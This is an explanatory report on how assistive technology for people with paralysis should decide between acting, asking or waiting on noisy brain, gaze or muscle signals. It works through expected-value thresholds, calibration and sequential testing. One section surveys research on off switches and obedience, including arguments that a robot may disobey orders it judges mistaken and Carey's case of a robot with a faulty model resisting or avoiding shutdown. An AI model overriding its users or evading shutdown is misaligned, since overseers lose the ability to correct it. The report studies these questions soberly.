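# How AI assistants should act on noisy signals of what a user wants

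## Noisy signals and the three choices open to an assistant

Some people operate machines through signals that carry only part of what they mean. Many of them have lost speech or movement to illness or injury. The signals may be brain activity, eye movements, faint muscle signals or gestures, and a program called a decoder turns them into a guess at a command, a letter or a word. The guess is often wrong, but the assistant that receives it, whether a robot arm or a piece of software, still has to decide what to do.

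Suppose a person who cannot speak or move looks at a cup on the table, and a decoder estimates a 70% chance that they want it. An assistant controlling a robot arm could fetch the cup, ask a question on a screen, or wait for more evidence. *AI as Design Material*, a set of university lecture slides on interaction design by Mutlu, labels these options act, ask and wait, following a 1999 analysis by Eric Horvitz. Fetching an unwanted cup is a minor mistake if the cup is empty and a more serious one if it holds hot tea. Waiting also has a downside, because a thirsty person who gets no response must start again.

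In this report, intent means what the user wants done now and would confirm if asked through a clear channel. The 70% is a goal probability, written p, which is the assistant's estimate of how likely it is that the user has a particular goal, given the evidence. A low-fidelity signal is an input that leaves the assistant with a substantial chance of getting the intent wrong.

### The channels and what corrupts them

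A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and decodes it into commands or text. The sharpest recordings come from electrodes implanted in the brain's outer layer, where they pick up the firing of small groups of neurons, but even these recordings drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions over five years in which one trial participant steered a cursor by attempting to move his hand. Baseline firing can change within minutes, and the directions of movement that the neurons respond to shift over days, because the electrodes move or degrade, the cells change, and the user's behaviour varies. One to two weeks after a decoder was trained, the median unintended pull on the cursor had grown to about four-fifths as strong as the user's full push, which makes control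 almost impossible.

Electrodes in other places give steadier but less detailed signals. In grids on the surface of the brain, for example, each contact sums the activity of many thousands of neurons. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports on five people with paralysis who had electrodes inside a blood vessel of the brain. Rest and attempted movement remained distinguishable in their recordings for a year. That is enough to operate a switch, but moving a cursor in any direction requires much more.

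Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery. It is cheap and portable, but interference from muscles, blinks and the surroundings often obscures the activity of interest (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*). Involuntary movements and tremors, which are common among the people who most need such devices, add to the problem. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, locates activity more precisely, but the equipment is expensive and not portable. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles and can detect the activity that remains when a person can no longer complete a movement. Its signals differ between users and change over time in the same user, so a decoder may become less accurate within a month.

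Gaze is a noisier signal than it looks. *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (Jacob, 1991) reports that the eye rests on a point for only 200 to 600 milliseconds at a time and jitters even then, without the person noticing. Jacob's tracker was accurate to one or two degrees, and one degree covers about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. It also gave the same output for a blink as for a failure of its camera. Equipment has improved since, but *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026), a study of smart glasses, still lists calibration offsets, sensor noise and drift among the causes of low accuracy.

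Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026) note in *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* that reaching in mid-air to gesture soon tires the shoulder, after which the hand trembles and needs larger targets.

At the far end, the signal is behaviour that the user never meant as an instruction. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* separates active BCIs, in which the user deliberately performs a mental task, from passive ones, which monitor states such as fatigue, workload or emotion. An assistant that dims the lights because the user seems tired is working from a passive signal. Even if the sensor detects the tiredness correctly, the user may not want the lights dimmed. According to Mutlu, inferring more from behaviour saves the user effort but leaves more room for error.

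### Whether, which and how

The 70% in the cup example can reflect three different doubts. The person may only be looking around, not giving a command. They may be asking for the glass beside the cup. Or they may want the cup held to their lips rather than set down in front of them. These doubts call for different responses, and a single probability does not show which ones are present.

Designers most easily overlook the possibility that the user is giving no command at all, because a decoder trained only on commands will interpret any signal as a command. Xiao, Kellis and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces*, point out that implanted electrodes keep recording brain activity when the user wants no movement, and the decoder turns that activity into erratic cursor motion. Preparing a movement also changes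 the signal before the user wants anything to happen. They therefore add a separate classifier that determines whether to move the cursor before the main decoder determines where. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys, using the cursor's actual motion as a reasonable but imperfect proxy for what the animals intended.

Speech BCIs raise the same doubt, and the signal they decode may be a private thought. Most require users to attempt to speak, which is tiring. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode silently imagined sentences at better than chance. When two participants counted shapes on a screen without being told to use words, a decoder trained on inner speech produced numbers that rose as they counted. The brain signal also contained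 a component that separated attempted from imagined speech, and in recorded data the team could train a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. They also tried an imagined keyword that unlocks the system. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time.

A designer can also remove the doubt by fixing when the user can give commands. A synchronous BCI reads the signal only in set windows after a cue and treats everything in a window as a command, but the user has to wait for the cue. An asynchronous BCI lets the user give commands at any time, so it must continuously tell commands from idleness.

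An assistant that is unsure which command the user means can resolve the doubt with more evidence of the same kind, such as a second look, another attempt at the imagined movement, or the answer to a question that lists the options. If the user wanted nothing, a question like "cup or glass?" helps little, because it has no right answer unless the screen also offers "neither".

The signal often does not include how to carry out the command. A decoder that outputs "cup" does not specify the grip, the speed or the angle of the rim, and waiting longer will not supply these details. The assistant has to rely on defaults, what it has learned about this user, or correction while the arm moves. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems in which the user only selects the goal and the robot does the rest, and others in which the user positions the robot's hand while the robot manages its orientation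 or grip force. Both are forms of shared autonomy, in which the user's input and the machine's plan jointly determine what happens.

### The Midas touch

A gaze-controlled interface has to work out whether the user is giving a command at all. People move their eyes to see, so if looking at an object also selects it, then, in Jacob's words, "Everywhere you look, another command is activated". Decades ago, he named this the Midas touch problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold. Ideally the interface would respond when the user wants it to and otherwise let them look around, but Jacob judged the two cases "impossible to distinguish in general". He had more success treating eye position as one piece of information among several than as a switch.

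The usual remedy is dwell time, where the system selects an object only after the gaze has rested on it for a fixed period. *Eyes on Many* (2026) still describes it as the most common solution. This brief wait filters out glances, but people also stare at things while thinking about something else, and a longer wait slows every deliberate choice. A second channel works better where the user has one, such as a pinch of the fingers or a spoken word to confirm the selection. The person looking at the cup has neither. For mixed-reality headsets, *Anticipation Before Action* (2026) examines a component of the EEG as a possible sign that a gaze is intentional, though the system would then rely on two noisy channels instead of one.

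Dastgheib and Pourmahdian compared pointing by gaze and by hand in 69 people. With gaze, 99% of errors were accidental selections, while with the hand, 96% were failures to hit the target. The study's design partly explains this difference. Gaze users selected a target by dwelling on it for half a second and hand users by clicking a mouse, so gaze users had no click to misplace and hand users could not select something by lingering on it. The study also simulated gaze using mouse movement with added lag and jitter, so the result is better evidence about dwell as a trigger than about eyes.

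### Kinds of error, and how far to trust a confidence

A false activation is an action taken when the user wanted none. A missed command is one the user intended but the assistant did not act on. A wrong command is an action other than the one the user wanted. For the person with the cup, these errors would mean that the arm moves when they want nothing, stays still when they want the cup, or brings the glass instead. If the assistant requires more confidence before it acts, false activations become rarer and missed commands more common.

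Sedi Nzakuna, D'Auria and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs*, counted swapped commands, missed commands and false activations in live use. Four healthy young men imagined moving their left or right limbs, or rested, while each of ten decoders read their EEG. Most errors were swaps of left and right. Missed commands clustered in one participant and false activations in two others, so the same decoder could miss one user's commands and act when another user had given none. A sample of four is too small to show how common each pattern is, but it casts doubt on using a single setting for everyone.

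Any rule for choosing among act, ask and wait depends on p, so it matters whether p is accurate. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of guesses that prove right. As Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, a model with 70% confidence should be correct 70% of the time. If a decoder makes 100 guesses at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

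Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. The analyst sorts the guesses into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the guesses:

ECE = Σ (guesses in bin ÷ all guesses) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the 100 guesses alone, ECE is 0.20. Adding 300 guesses at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right, lowers the ECE of the whole set to 0.05 because the new guesses have a gap of zero. The guesses at 90% are still as overconfident as before, and they are the ones on which an assistant is most likely to act. ECE also ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. A decoder can be well calibrated without being useful. For example, one that picks among four commands at random and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

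Overconfidence is common. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated. Suurmeijer and colleagues found that all the neural-network EEG decoders they tested were overconfident, while one older method, which compares each recording with a typical pattern for each command, was underconfident. But Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, found that a decoder of that same older family was overconfident. It averaged 73% confidence at 30% accuracy, where guessing among the four robot commands would give 25%, and its ECE was 0.41.

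The two teams had one dataset in common, so differences between people's brains don't explain why their results disagree. Kim and Parker Jones split the recordings by session, in order of time, to imitate deployment, while Suurmeijer and colleagues held back a fifth of each person's data. Drift between sessions probably explains much of the disagreement, though the two decoders were not identical. If so, a decoder's calibration depends on the conditions it is used in, and a figure from the day of training may not hold a week later. If the 70% for the cup had come from the decoder that Kim and Parker Jones tested, the true chance might have been closer to 30%.

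### What a question costs

Asking is less safe than it looks when p is middling, because answering takes effort and the answer usually comes through the same channel that caused the doubt. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes a robot arm that users directed with brain and eye signals to fetch a drink. With the machine's help, they issued on average 9.4 commands in 0.99 minutes, or about six seconds per command, whereas an able-bodied person can say yes in well under a second. In trials by Sedi Nzakuna and colleagues, participants had up to three attempts in ten seconds to get one command recognised, and most of them rated the time pressure and effort as excessive.

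The assistant may also misread the reply. Suppose the channel conveys a yes or no correctly 85% of the time, and p is 70% before the question. A decoded yes raises p to about 93%. A decoded no lowers it only to about 29%, so more than a quarter of the people whose answer was decoded as no would want the cup. Gaze has another problem, because the user has to look at the words "yes" and "no" to read them.

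Waiting can spare the user a question, but it helps only if new evidence keeps arriving. It also delays the response, a trade-off Jacob faced on a small scale. His program reported where the eye had settled after 100 milliseconds, and averaging for longer would have given a more accurate position but slowed the interface.

Offline studies analyse recorded data, so they can measure how often a decoder errs but not how the user would react to its output. In closed-loop studies the user sees the output and responds to it, which changes the results. Sedi Nzakuna and colleagues found that their decoders' offline ranking did not reliably predict their ranking in live use. Studies of everyday use show whether a system keeps working with no researcher present, but they usually cover very few people. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows one man through 19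 months and more than 3,800 hours at home.

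## Theory: when acting, asking or waiting has the highest expected value

Whether an assistant should fetch the cup on a 70% guess depends on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) combines the two in a rule for software that has to guess what people want. A designer gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. For each option, the software multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected utility. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

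### Six utilities and two thresholds

Horvitz considers one goal at a time. The user either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), and the software can act, ask or do nothing, which makes six outcomes. With the goal probability p, the expected utility (EU) of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, ¬G)

and the equations for asking and doing nothing have the same form. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line. Acting is usually the worst option if the user wants nothing and the best if they have the goal, so its line starts lowest and ends highest. Doing nothing is the reverse, and asking lies in between at both ends. At any p, the best option is the one whose line is on top. If asking is cheap enough, there are two crossing points that matter. Below the lower threshold the software should do nothing, above the upper one it should act, and between them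 it should ask.

Suppose these are the utilities for the person with the cup:

| | User wants the cup | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 even if the user wants the cup, because they can try again. The values for asking assume that the assistant always reads the answer correctly. After a yes it fetches the cup (1), after a no it leaves the user in peace (0.8), and either way the question costs 0.1 in time and effort. The three lines are then

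EU(act) = p
EU(ask) = 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p
EU(wait) = 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

Asking has a higher expected value than waiting once p exceeds the point where 0.7 + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.4p, which is p = 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. Acting has a higher expected value than asking once p exceeds the point where p = 0.7 + 0.2p, which is p = 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875. At 70%, the assistant should therefore ask, because asking has an expected value of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for acting and 0.52 for waiting.

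An assistant that cannot ask has a single threshold of about 0.57, where p = 0.8 − 0.4p. This threshold equals the loss from a false activation (0.8) divided by the sum of the losses from a false activation and a missed command (0.8 + 0.6).

The thresholds depend on the stakes. If the cup is empty and fetching it by mistake is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the assistant should act when p is at least 0.67. If the cup holds hot tea and the mistake is worth −1, the threshold rises to 0.94. (Horvitz's scale runs from zero to one, but −1 works here because only the differences between utilities affect the thresholds.) In Horvitz's similar examples from office work, the threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the software does nothing.

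### LookOut and the option of doing less

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or see their calendar. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut drafted an appointment when the probability was high, asked the user when it was middling, and did nothing when it was low, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for a reply. If none came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer when the probability was high or when the user made a sound like "hmmm".

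LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A robot arm could similarly slide the cup within reach instead of lifting it to the person's lips. Suppose sliding the cup is worth 0.95 if the user wants it and 0.6 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants the cup, the expected value of sliding it is 0.6 + 0.35p. This is the highest of the four options between p = 0.67 and p = 0.92, so sliding the cup replaces some of the questions and some of the full actions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) generalises the rule to any number of options. The best choice at each p is the option with the highest expected value, and asking may not be the best choice at any p.

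Horvitz also studied when to offer help. Users took longer to turn to the calendar after opening longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, and designers can also train a model to find the thresholds. Mutlu notes that LookOut remained a research prototype. Horvitz reports no trial of whether its thresholds served users better than a simpler rule, so the case for them rests on the expected-value calculation.

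### When the assistant misreads the answer

Because answers usually come through the same noisy channel as commands, let q be the share of them that the assistant reads correctly. If the user wants the cup, a correct reading leads to acting (1) and a misreading to waiting (0.4). If they do not want it, a correct reading leads to waiting (0.8) and a misreading to acting (0). With the cost of 0.1, the utilities of asking become

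u(ask, G) = q + 0.4(1 − q) − 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.6q
u(ask, ¬G) = 0.8q − 0.1

At q = 0.8 these are 0.78 and 0.54, so EU(ask) = 0.54 + 0.24p. Asking is better than waiting when p is above 0.26 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.41, and acting is better than asking when p is above 0.54 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.71. Asking is still barely the best choice for the 70% cup, with an expected value of only 0.708, compared with 0.70 for acting.

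| Answers read correctly | Range of p in which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 to 0.875 |
| 90% | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Below about 65% | none |

The range closes at p = 4/7 (about 0.57), where acting and waiting are equally good and asking adds the most value. Setting the value of asking at that point equal to 4/7 gives 4.8q = 3.1, so q is about 0.65. This cut-off depends on the utilities. In the hot tea example, asking is worthwhile down to an accuracy of about 61%, because it can prevent more harm.

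Asking twice does not make up for an unreliable channel here. With 80% accuracy, any reply to a worthwhile question moves p out of the range where another would be worth asking. This calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the electrodes have drifted, the second answer may be wrong in the same way as the first.

An overconfident p pushes the assistant towards acting. If the decoder reports 90% when the true chance is 70%, the assistant acts, which is worth 0.70, although a question with a reliable answer would have been worth 0.84. The loss can be much larger. The decoder that Kim and Parker Jones tested averaged 73% confidence at 30% accuracy. With a perfect answer channel, an assistant using it would ask at 73%, which is also the right choice at 30%. If the assistant reads only 80% of answers correctly, 73% is above the upper threshold, so it acts. At a true chance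 of 30%, acting is worth 0.30, while waiting is worth 0.68. When asking is the best choice over a wide range of p, many calibration errors don't change what the assistant should do, but misread answers narrow that range.

Overconfidence also makes an answer less likely to change the assistant's decision. Starting from 70%, a decoded no at 80% accuracy lowers p to 37%, and the assistant leaves the cup alone. Starting from 90%, the same no lowers p only to 69%. If the assistant must then choose between acting and waiting, it will fetch the cup despite the no.

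### Waiting as buying evidence

The 1999 rule gives doing nothing a fixed value, but an assistant that waits usually keeps receiving signals. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz listed additional sensing, along with dialogue, as a reason to pause. The assistant then has to decide how long to keep observing.

The statistician Abraham Wald gave an answer in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. For each new observation x, the tester works out how likely it is if the user has the goal, relative to how likely it is if they do not. The tester adds up the logarithms of these ratios and continues as long as the total stays between two limits:

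log(β ÷ (1 − α)) < Σ log[P(x | G) ÷ P(x | ¬G)] < log((1 − β) ÷ α)

Here α is the rate of false activations that the designer will accept and β the rate of missed commands.

Suppose the odds on the cup start even and each look at the signal is right 80% of the time. A look that favours the cup multiplies the odds by four, and one that goes against it divides them by four. If the designer accepts a 6% rate for each kind of error, the stopping limits are odds of about 16 to 1 either way, so the assistant can stop once one side leads by two looks. That takes about three looks on average, whereas a majority vote over a fixed number of looks needs five to reach the same 94% accuracy. The stopping rule needs fewer looks on average because it stops after two when they agree, though a mixed run can take much longer.

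Each look also delays the response. If the delay costs c, another look is worth taking when

Σ P(x) × V(pₓ) − V(p) > c

where V(p) is the value of the best choice at p and pₓ is the goal probability after observing x. The left side is the value of the information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s and 1960s. With the utilities for the cup, an 80% accurate look is worth 0.21 at p = 0.57 and 0.11 at p = 0.70. At p = 0.85 it is worth nothing, because even a look that goes against the cup leaves p at 0.59, where an assistant choosing between acting and waiting would still act. If a look costs 0.02, a single one is worth taking anywhere between p = 0.28 and p = 0.82. In these terms a question is just an expensive look, and it is worth the extra cost only if the answer is more reliable than the signal that the assistant gets for free.

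Wald's test ends in one decision, whereas an assistant that moves an arm makes many, and each can change what it observes next. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the situation, here the user's goal, stays hidden. The assistant keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every possible goal, and updates it after each signal. The value of a belief is

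V(b) = max over actions a of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

where r is the expected immediate reward, o the next observation, b′ the belief after it, and γ a number just below one that discounts later rewards. Asking and waiting need no special rule here. They are actions that bring little or no immediate reward but lead to better-informed beliefs. The model can also favour moves that serve several goals at once, such as reaching towards a cup and a glass that stand side by side. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so robots that plan this way use approximations.

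One approximation looks only a step or two ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a weighted list of candidate intents. When it values an action, it includes the chance that the user will correct it, which it takes to be one minus the weight of the leading candidate. If the cup had a weight of 70%, that chance would be 30%. Each possible correction burdens the user but also shows what they wanted. If the burden is small, the assistant can learn what the user wants by acting as well as by asking, so it matters a lot how easily an action can be undone.

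### Why an uncertain machine has reason to defer

Researchers who study the control of advanced AI use the same expected-value calculation to ask whether a machine would let a person stop it. Their model is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this game, a person and a machine both work towards what the person values, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's actions. The model is related to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on digital assistants that infer a hidden goal.

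*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case. A robot can take an action that is worth an unknown amount U to the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off. If the robot aims at the person's good and the person always chooses correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options, because the person stops the robot only when the action would have done harm. Proposing is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

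*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a software assistant that may book an expensive hotel. The assistant believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that the user will approve, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

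The advantage of asking shrinks when the assistant is more certain or the answer is less reliable. In Neth's next example, the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the assistant misreads the user's answers, or the answers mislead it, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value. The same calculation for the first hotel gives a limit of about 31%. The assistant can therefore tolerate more errors in the answers when it is less certain to begin with.

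A condition that follows from the analysis by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, shows which errors matter. If the action looks worthwhile on average, deferring beats acting when

P(bad) × P(stop | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(stop | good) × average gain

The left side is the harm that the person's veto prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when a stop comes through by mistake. If the action is very probably good, even a few false stops can outweigh all the correct ones.

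Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. Their person is "noisily rational", meaning that they make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and a correction is any reply that overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is favoured when uncertainty (σ²) is greater and when the person's approval closely follows the action's value. But a decoder is as likely to misread a yes about hot tea as a yes about an empty cup. Neth's fixed error rate therefore seems the better model for low-fidelity signals, and under it deferring offers less protection when the stakes are high.

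Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, but that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. They are right about the adult's judgement, but the formulas include only how reliable the reply is, not whether errors come from the person's judgement or from misreading their answer. If a decoder misreads a fifth of a clear-headed person's answers, the machine has the same statistical reason to override them as it would with someone who is confused a fifth of the time. The remedy for misreading is different, because a designer can improve the channel or offer another way to confirm.

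In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it too uncertain leaves it of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if people sometimes choose badly and the machine is certain of what they want, deferring is never its best option.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. A machine that defers carries out whatever answer it receives, while one that learns considers the answer and then decides for itself. With the second hotel and 2% misread answers, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Learning is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the room whatever the user replied, so the user would see it ask a question and then ignore the answer.

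The machine may also know something that the person does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a user wants to delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always asks permission, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer, the average payoff is 1.75. They also found cases in which the machine defers less, under the best joint strategy, when it and the person can communicate more.

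*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never requests a shutdown when none is needed. A decoder that sometimes produces a false "stop" breaks this condition even if the person never makes a mistake.

### The dispute over obedience

An off switch concerns a single proposal, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders and may follow or disobey each one. The robot infers what the person values from the orders, allowing for some of them being mistakes. The paper compares it with a robot that follows every order. If its model of the person is right, the inferring robot does at least as well on average. It does better unless the person never errs, but this requires it to disobey some orders.

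In simulations by Milli and colleagues, with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less as it learned more. It eventually gained most from disobedience when the person's orders were noisiest, but it also learned most slowly from those orders. A robot with a noisy user therefore spends a long early period knowing little and having weak grounds for overruling anyone. For that period, Milli and colleagues recommend an inference method that gives people the benefit of the doubt. The robot looks for the preferences that best explain the orders so far, without assuming beforehand which preferences are likely. It then follows the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice.

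All this depends on the robot's model of what people care about. When the researchers left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more and still did better than the fully obedient robot, so they advise including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period, ten orders long in their simulations, in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model would have led it to the same choices. If not, it keeps obeying.

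Their recommended method also makes the same choices if the robot misjudges how noisy the person is. That result covers the amount of noise but not its form. The model assumes that people choose good actions more often than bad ones, but a decoder confuses commands whose signals look alike, such as left and right, regardless of their consequences. A robot that expects harmful orders to be rare could treat such an error as evidence of an unusual preference.

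Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is needed most when the robot's model is wrong, the case the theorems exclude. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 to the person because it calculates a large benefit. That 5% chance lowers the average by 2.5, and since the person can gain at most 2, the expected result is negative whatever orders they give. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the same error makes stopping look like a loss. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

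The trial period does not remove the problem. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. During the trial, the person always orders the good action and the robot's model predicts every order correctly, but afterward the robot performs the bad one. An arm controller that gives "stop" and "rest" the same label could pass the trial in the same way.

Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. Hard-coding the stop command is not always enough, since a robot that expects to lose by being stopped may avoid situations in which the command works. This worry applies less to a robot arm that fetches cups than to the advanced systems Carey has in mind. For the arm, a fixed stop is a low-risk precaution, because a false stop usually causes only a delay. The module still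 depends on the stop signal being detected reliably.

An *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether the machine's freedom to disobey is a feature or a bug. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later Alignment Forum post, offers a partial defence. It grants that a wrong model defeats the guarantee but points out that the framework's creators never believed otherwise. It also questions whether strict deference is desirable, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. A robot that asks only when it is unsure would be better, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical methods for making machines accept shutdown greatly reduce performance, and that the arguments for needing them are incomplete.

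An assistant with noisy input can reconcile the two sides of the debate by using a fixed stop to protect against harm that the user could not reverse, and the expected-value rule for everyday choices. The rule cannot provide that protection itself because it relies on p, which may be wrong.

### What the rule takes for granted

The thresholds are only as precise as the utilities used to calculate them, and in practice nobody knows that a question reduces utility by 0.1. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of software agents, treats the burden on a user's attention as different for each person and unknown in advance, so it reports the burden at which two ways of asking are equally good. For the cup at 70%, with reliable answers, asking beats acting as long as a question reduces utility by less than 0.24. A designer may find it easier to judge whether the true reduction is above or below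 that figure than to estimate it exactly.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that no single precise utility function describes human preferences. People may be unable to rank some outcomes. One cautious response is to calculate the thresholds for a range of utilities. If fetching the cup by mistake could be worth anything from −1 to 0.5, the threshold for acting is between 0.67 and 0.94. The assistant can act when the probability is above 0.94, whatever the true value is, and ask at lower probabilities where asking has a higher expected value than waiting.

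The rule also assumes that the assistant's list of goals is complete. Suppose the decoder can choose only between "cup" and "glass", and gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If there is a 20% chance that the user wants something else, such as an open window, the true probability of "cup" may be only 56%. That drop is enough to make waiting better than acting for an assistant that cannot ask. Adding "something else" to the list helps, and follows the advice of Milli and colleagues to err towards a richer model. The list of replies available to the user should be complete too. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that a robot with several tasks ahead may ignore an order to shut down, because it could still be useful in another way. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", removes that reason. A user who wants nothing now but may want help later also needs a "wait" option on the screen.

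Horvitz's calculation treats each decision separately, while a user faces hundreds of them. One question may be little trouble, but by the thirtieth of the day the user is tired and their signal may be worse. Timing also matters within a single task, since a question asked before the arm moves can prevent a wrong reach, while one asked at the end can prevent only the last step. A POMDP can represent these effects, but the designer then has to specify how tiredness, trust and signal quality change over time, and Carey's objection applies again if that model is wrong.

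Finally, the rule assumes that asking reveals a wish without changing it. Neth notes that a proposal can alter what a person prefers, and that a machine that aims to satisfy preferences might gain by making them easier to satisfy. Even an innocent question can change a preference somewhat. A person who was only looking around may become thirsty when asked about the cup and sincerely say yes, although they weren't requesting anything when they looked at it. If intent is what the user would confirm when asked, the question has created the intent it was supposed to measure. An assistant that learns from such answers will count a false alarm as a correct guess and become more confident the next time the user looks at the cup.

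## Studies of recorded signals and simulated errors

The rule for choosing whether to act, ask or wait assumes that the goal probability p is already known. When a user writes through a BCI, p usually combines the decoded signal with a language prior, which is the set of probabilities a language model assigns to the next letters or words. Researchers can study this combination without a live user by replaying recorded brain activity or adding errors to finished text. This lets them test thousands of messages under the same conditions and compare each output with a known correct answer.

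### How signal and expectation combine

For each word the user might mean, Bayes' rule multiplies two numbers:

P(word | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word | context)

The decoder estimates how well the signal fits each candidate word, and the language prior estimates how likely that word is given the text so far. Multiplying the two estimates gives each word a score, and dividing that score by the sum of all the scores gives the word's probability.

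Suppose a user wants to write "call Tam", and the decoder has narrowed the name to Tam or Tom. The signal is four times as likely if the user means Tam as if they mean Tom, so on its own it would make Tam 80% probable. But Tom is a much more common name, and the language model gives it 50 times the probability of Tam. The odds of Tam are then 4 × 1/50 = 0.08, a probability of about 7%. The system writes "Tom" with 93% confidence, although the signal favored Tam. If mistakes and questions carry the same penalties as in the first cup example, 93% is above the threshold for acting, so an assistant that places calls would call Tom without asking.

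The 93% may even be well calibrated, meaning that 93% of the people who produce this signal after "call" do want Tom. The errors would then fall repeatedly on users whose friends, medicines or home towns have unusual names. More evidence would help, though slowly. Three independent signals of the same strength would multiply the odds of Tam by 64 instead of 4 and raise its probability to 56%. A prior learned from the user's own messages helps more. If this user mentions Tam as often as Tom, a single signal raises the probability of Tam to 80%.

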